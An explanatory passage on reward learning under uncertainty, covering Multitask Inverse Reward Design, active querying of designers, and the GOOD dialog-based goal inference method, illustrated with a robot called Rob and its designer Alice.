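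He and Dragan simulated a somewhat careless designer, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the robot assumed a $\beta$ of 1. Their system still did better than competing methods, but they measured the regret of plans based on the posterior's average reward, which would not reveal overconfidence.

### When two sources disagree

Rob's sources of evidence can contradict each other. Alice's written reward might give a grass cell a weight of −1, while a reward that Rob learned by watching her gardeners gives it a weight of −9. Under the Gaussian reading described earlier, Rob would conclude that the true weight is almost certainly between −6.4 and −3.6, even though neither source supports any value in that range.

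Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have been trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one of the models that the robot uses to interpret her words and choices must be wrong, but multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that both are right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to use a broader posterior instead.

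Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, builds this posterior from behaviour:

1. Draw a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in the training environment, using the first reward for a share $b$ of them and the second reward for the rest.
3. Find a reward that leads to the same average feature counts as this mixture of runs.
4. Repeat with new values of $b$ to build up a sample of rewards.

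If one reward sends Rob over the lawn (six steps, four of them on grass) and the other sends him along the dirt path (ten steps, none on grass), a mixture with a quarter of the runs on the lawn averages nine steps and one grass cell. With a true grass weight of −2, the mixture is worth −11, compared with −14 for the lawn and −10 for the dirt path. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in the sample is never worse for the person than following the worse of the two original rewards. The guarantee holds for the environment in which the robot simulated the runs, but in Hawaii, a reward that fits the mixture could lead to a worse result than either original reward.

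A broader posterior protects the robot against more mistakes but gives it less guidance. In a simulated kitchen, flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. With the method above, a robot that tries to keep its options open makes dough, since neither reward would lead it to make pasta. A variant adds rewards that take each weight from either source, including one that gives zero for both cake and toast. The robot then leaves the flour alone, in case both high weights are mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on what went wrong, which the robot doesn't know.

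Rob can at least use the disagreement to decide what to ask. In another of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If an hour is worth $2 to her, the $6 flight is best, but an assistant that relied only on her statement or only on her past purchases would not have picked it. An assistant whose posterior includes such compromises has reason to check with her before it buys a ticket.

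Combining sources doesn't help when they all overlook the same thing. If Alice and a colleague both tuned their rewards on maps without lava, their rewards don't conflict over lava. If both rewards lead to the same bad behaviour, the method above preserves it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to accept this drawback to learn anything from agreement.

### Questions the robot cannot generate

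Rob can ask only about situations that it can represent. The system that He and Dragan built could search 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones, but none of them included an icy road. They say that their method works best when the development set includes every scenario the robot will meet in deployment, and that the robot may otherwise fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their test met this condition, because the deployment set had the same kinds of objects as the development set, in a narrower range of positions.

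A robot that talks to its designer can raise a new possibility without a simulator. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants built on language models that keep a list of what the user might want. Someone who first asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy. The assistant can add, change and remove goals during the conversation, whereas earlier frameworks required a fixed list.

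In their method, called GOOD, a language model proposes sets of goals after each exchange, including goals the user hasn't stated, and removes those that no longer fit. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. Each set's wins and losses are used to estimate how plausible it is and how uncertain that estimate is. The assistant acts on sets that are plausible enough and can ask about the others.

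Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison ranked one of them first every time, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than the alternatives. The assistant could recognise the right candidate but often failed to generate it. Rob has the same difficulty with lava, which better questions about the terrain already on its list won't solve.

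Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD in whole conversations about grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each domain, at least one version matched or beat assistants that relied on the full conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Language models played the users and judged most of the results. In a small check on the grocery and robot tasks, human raters' scores put the methods in a similar order to the model's scores.

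Nobody has yet used such a dialogue to extend the training environment for inverse reward design. Before anyone has built a map with lava on it, Rob could ask Alice in words whether the robot will ever encounter ground hot enough to burn someone. If she said yes, she would have a reason to add the map and tune the reward there, although her answer wouldn't supply a weight. The makers should also ask other people what the robot might encounter, since someone who had worked in Hawaii would probably have mentioned lava at the start.
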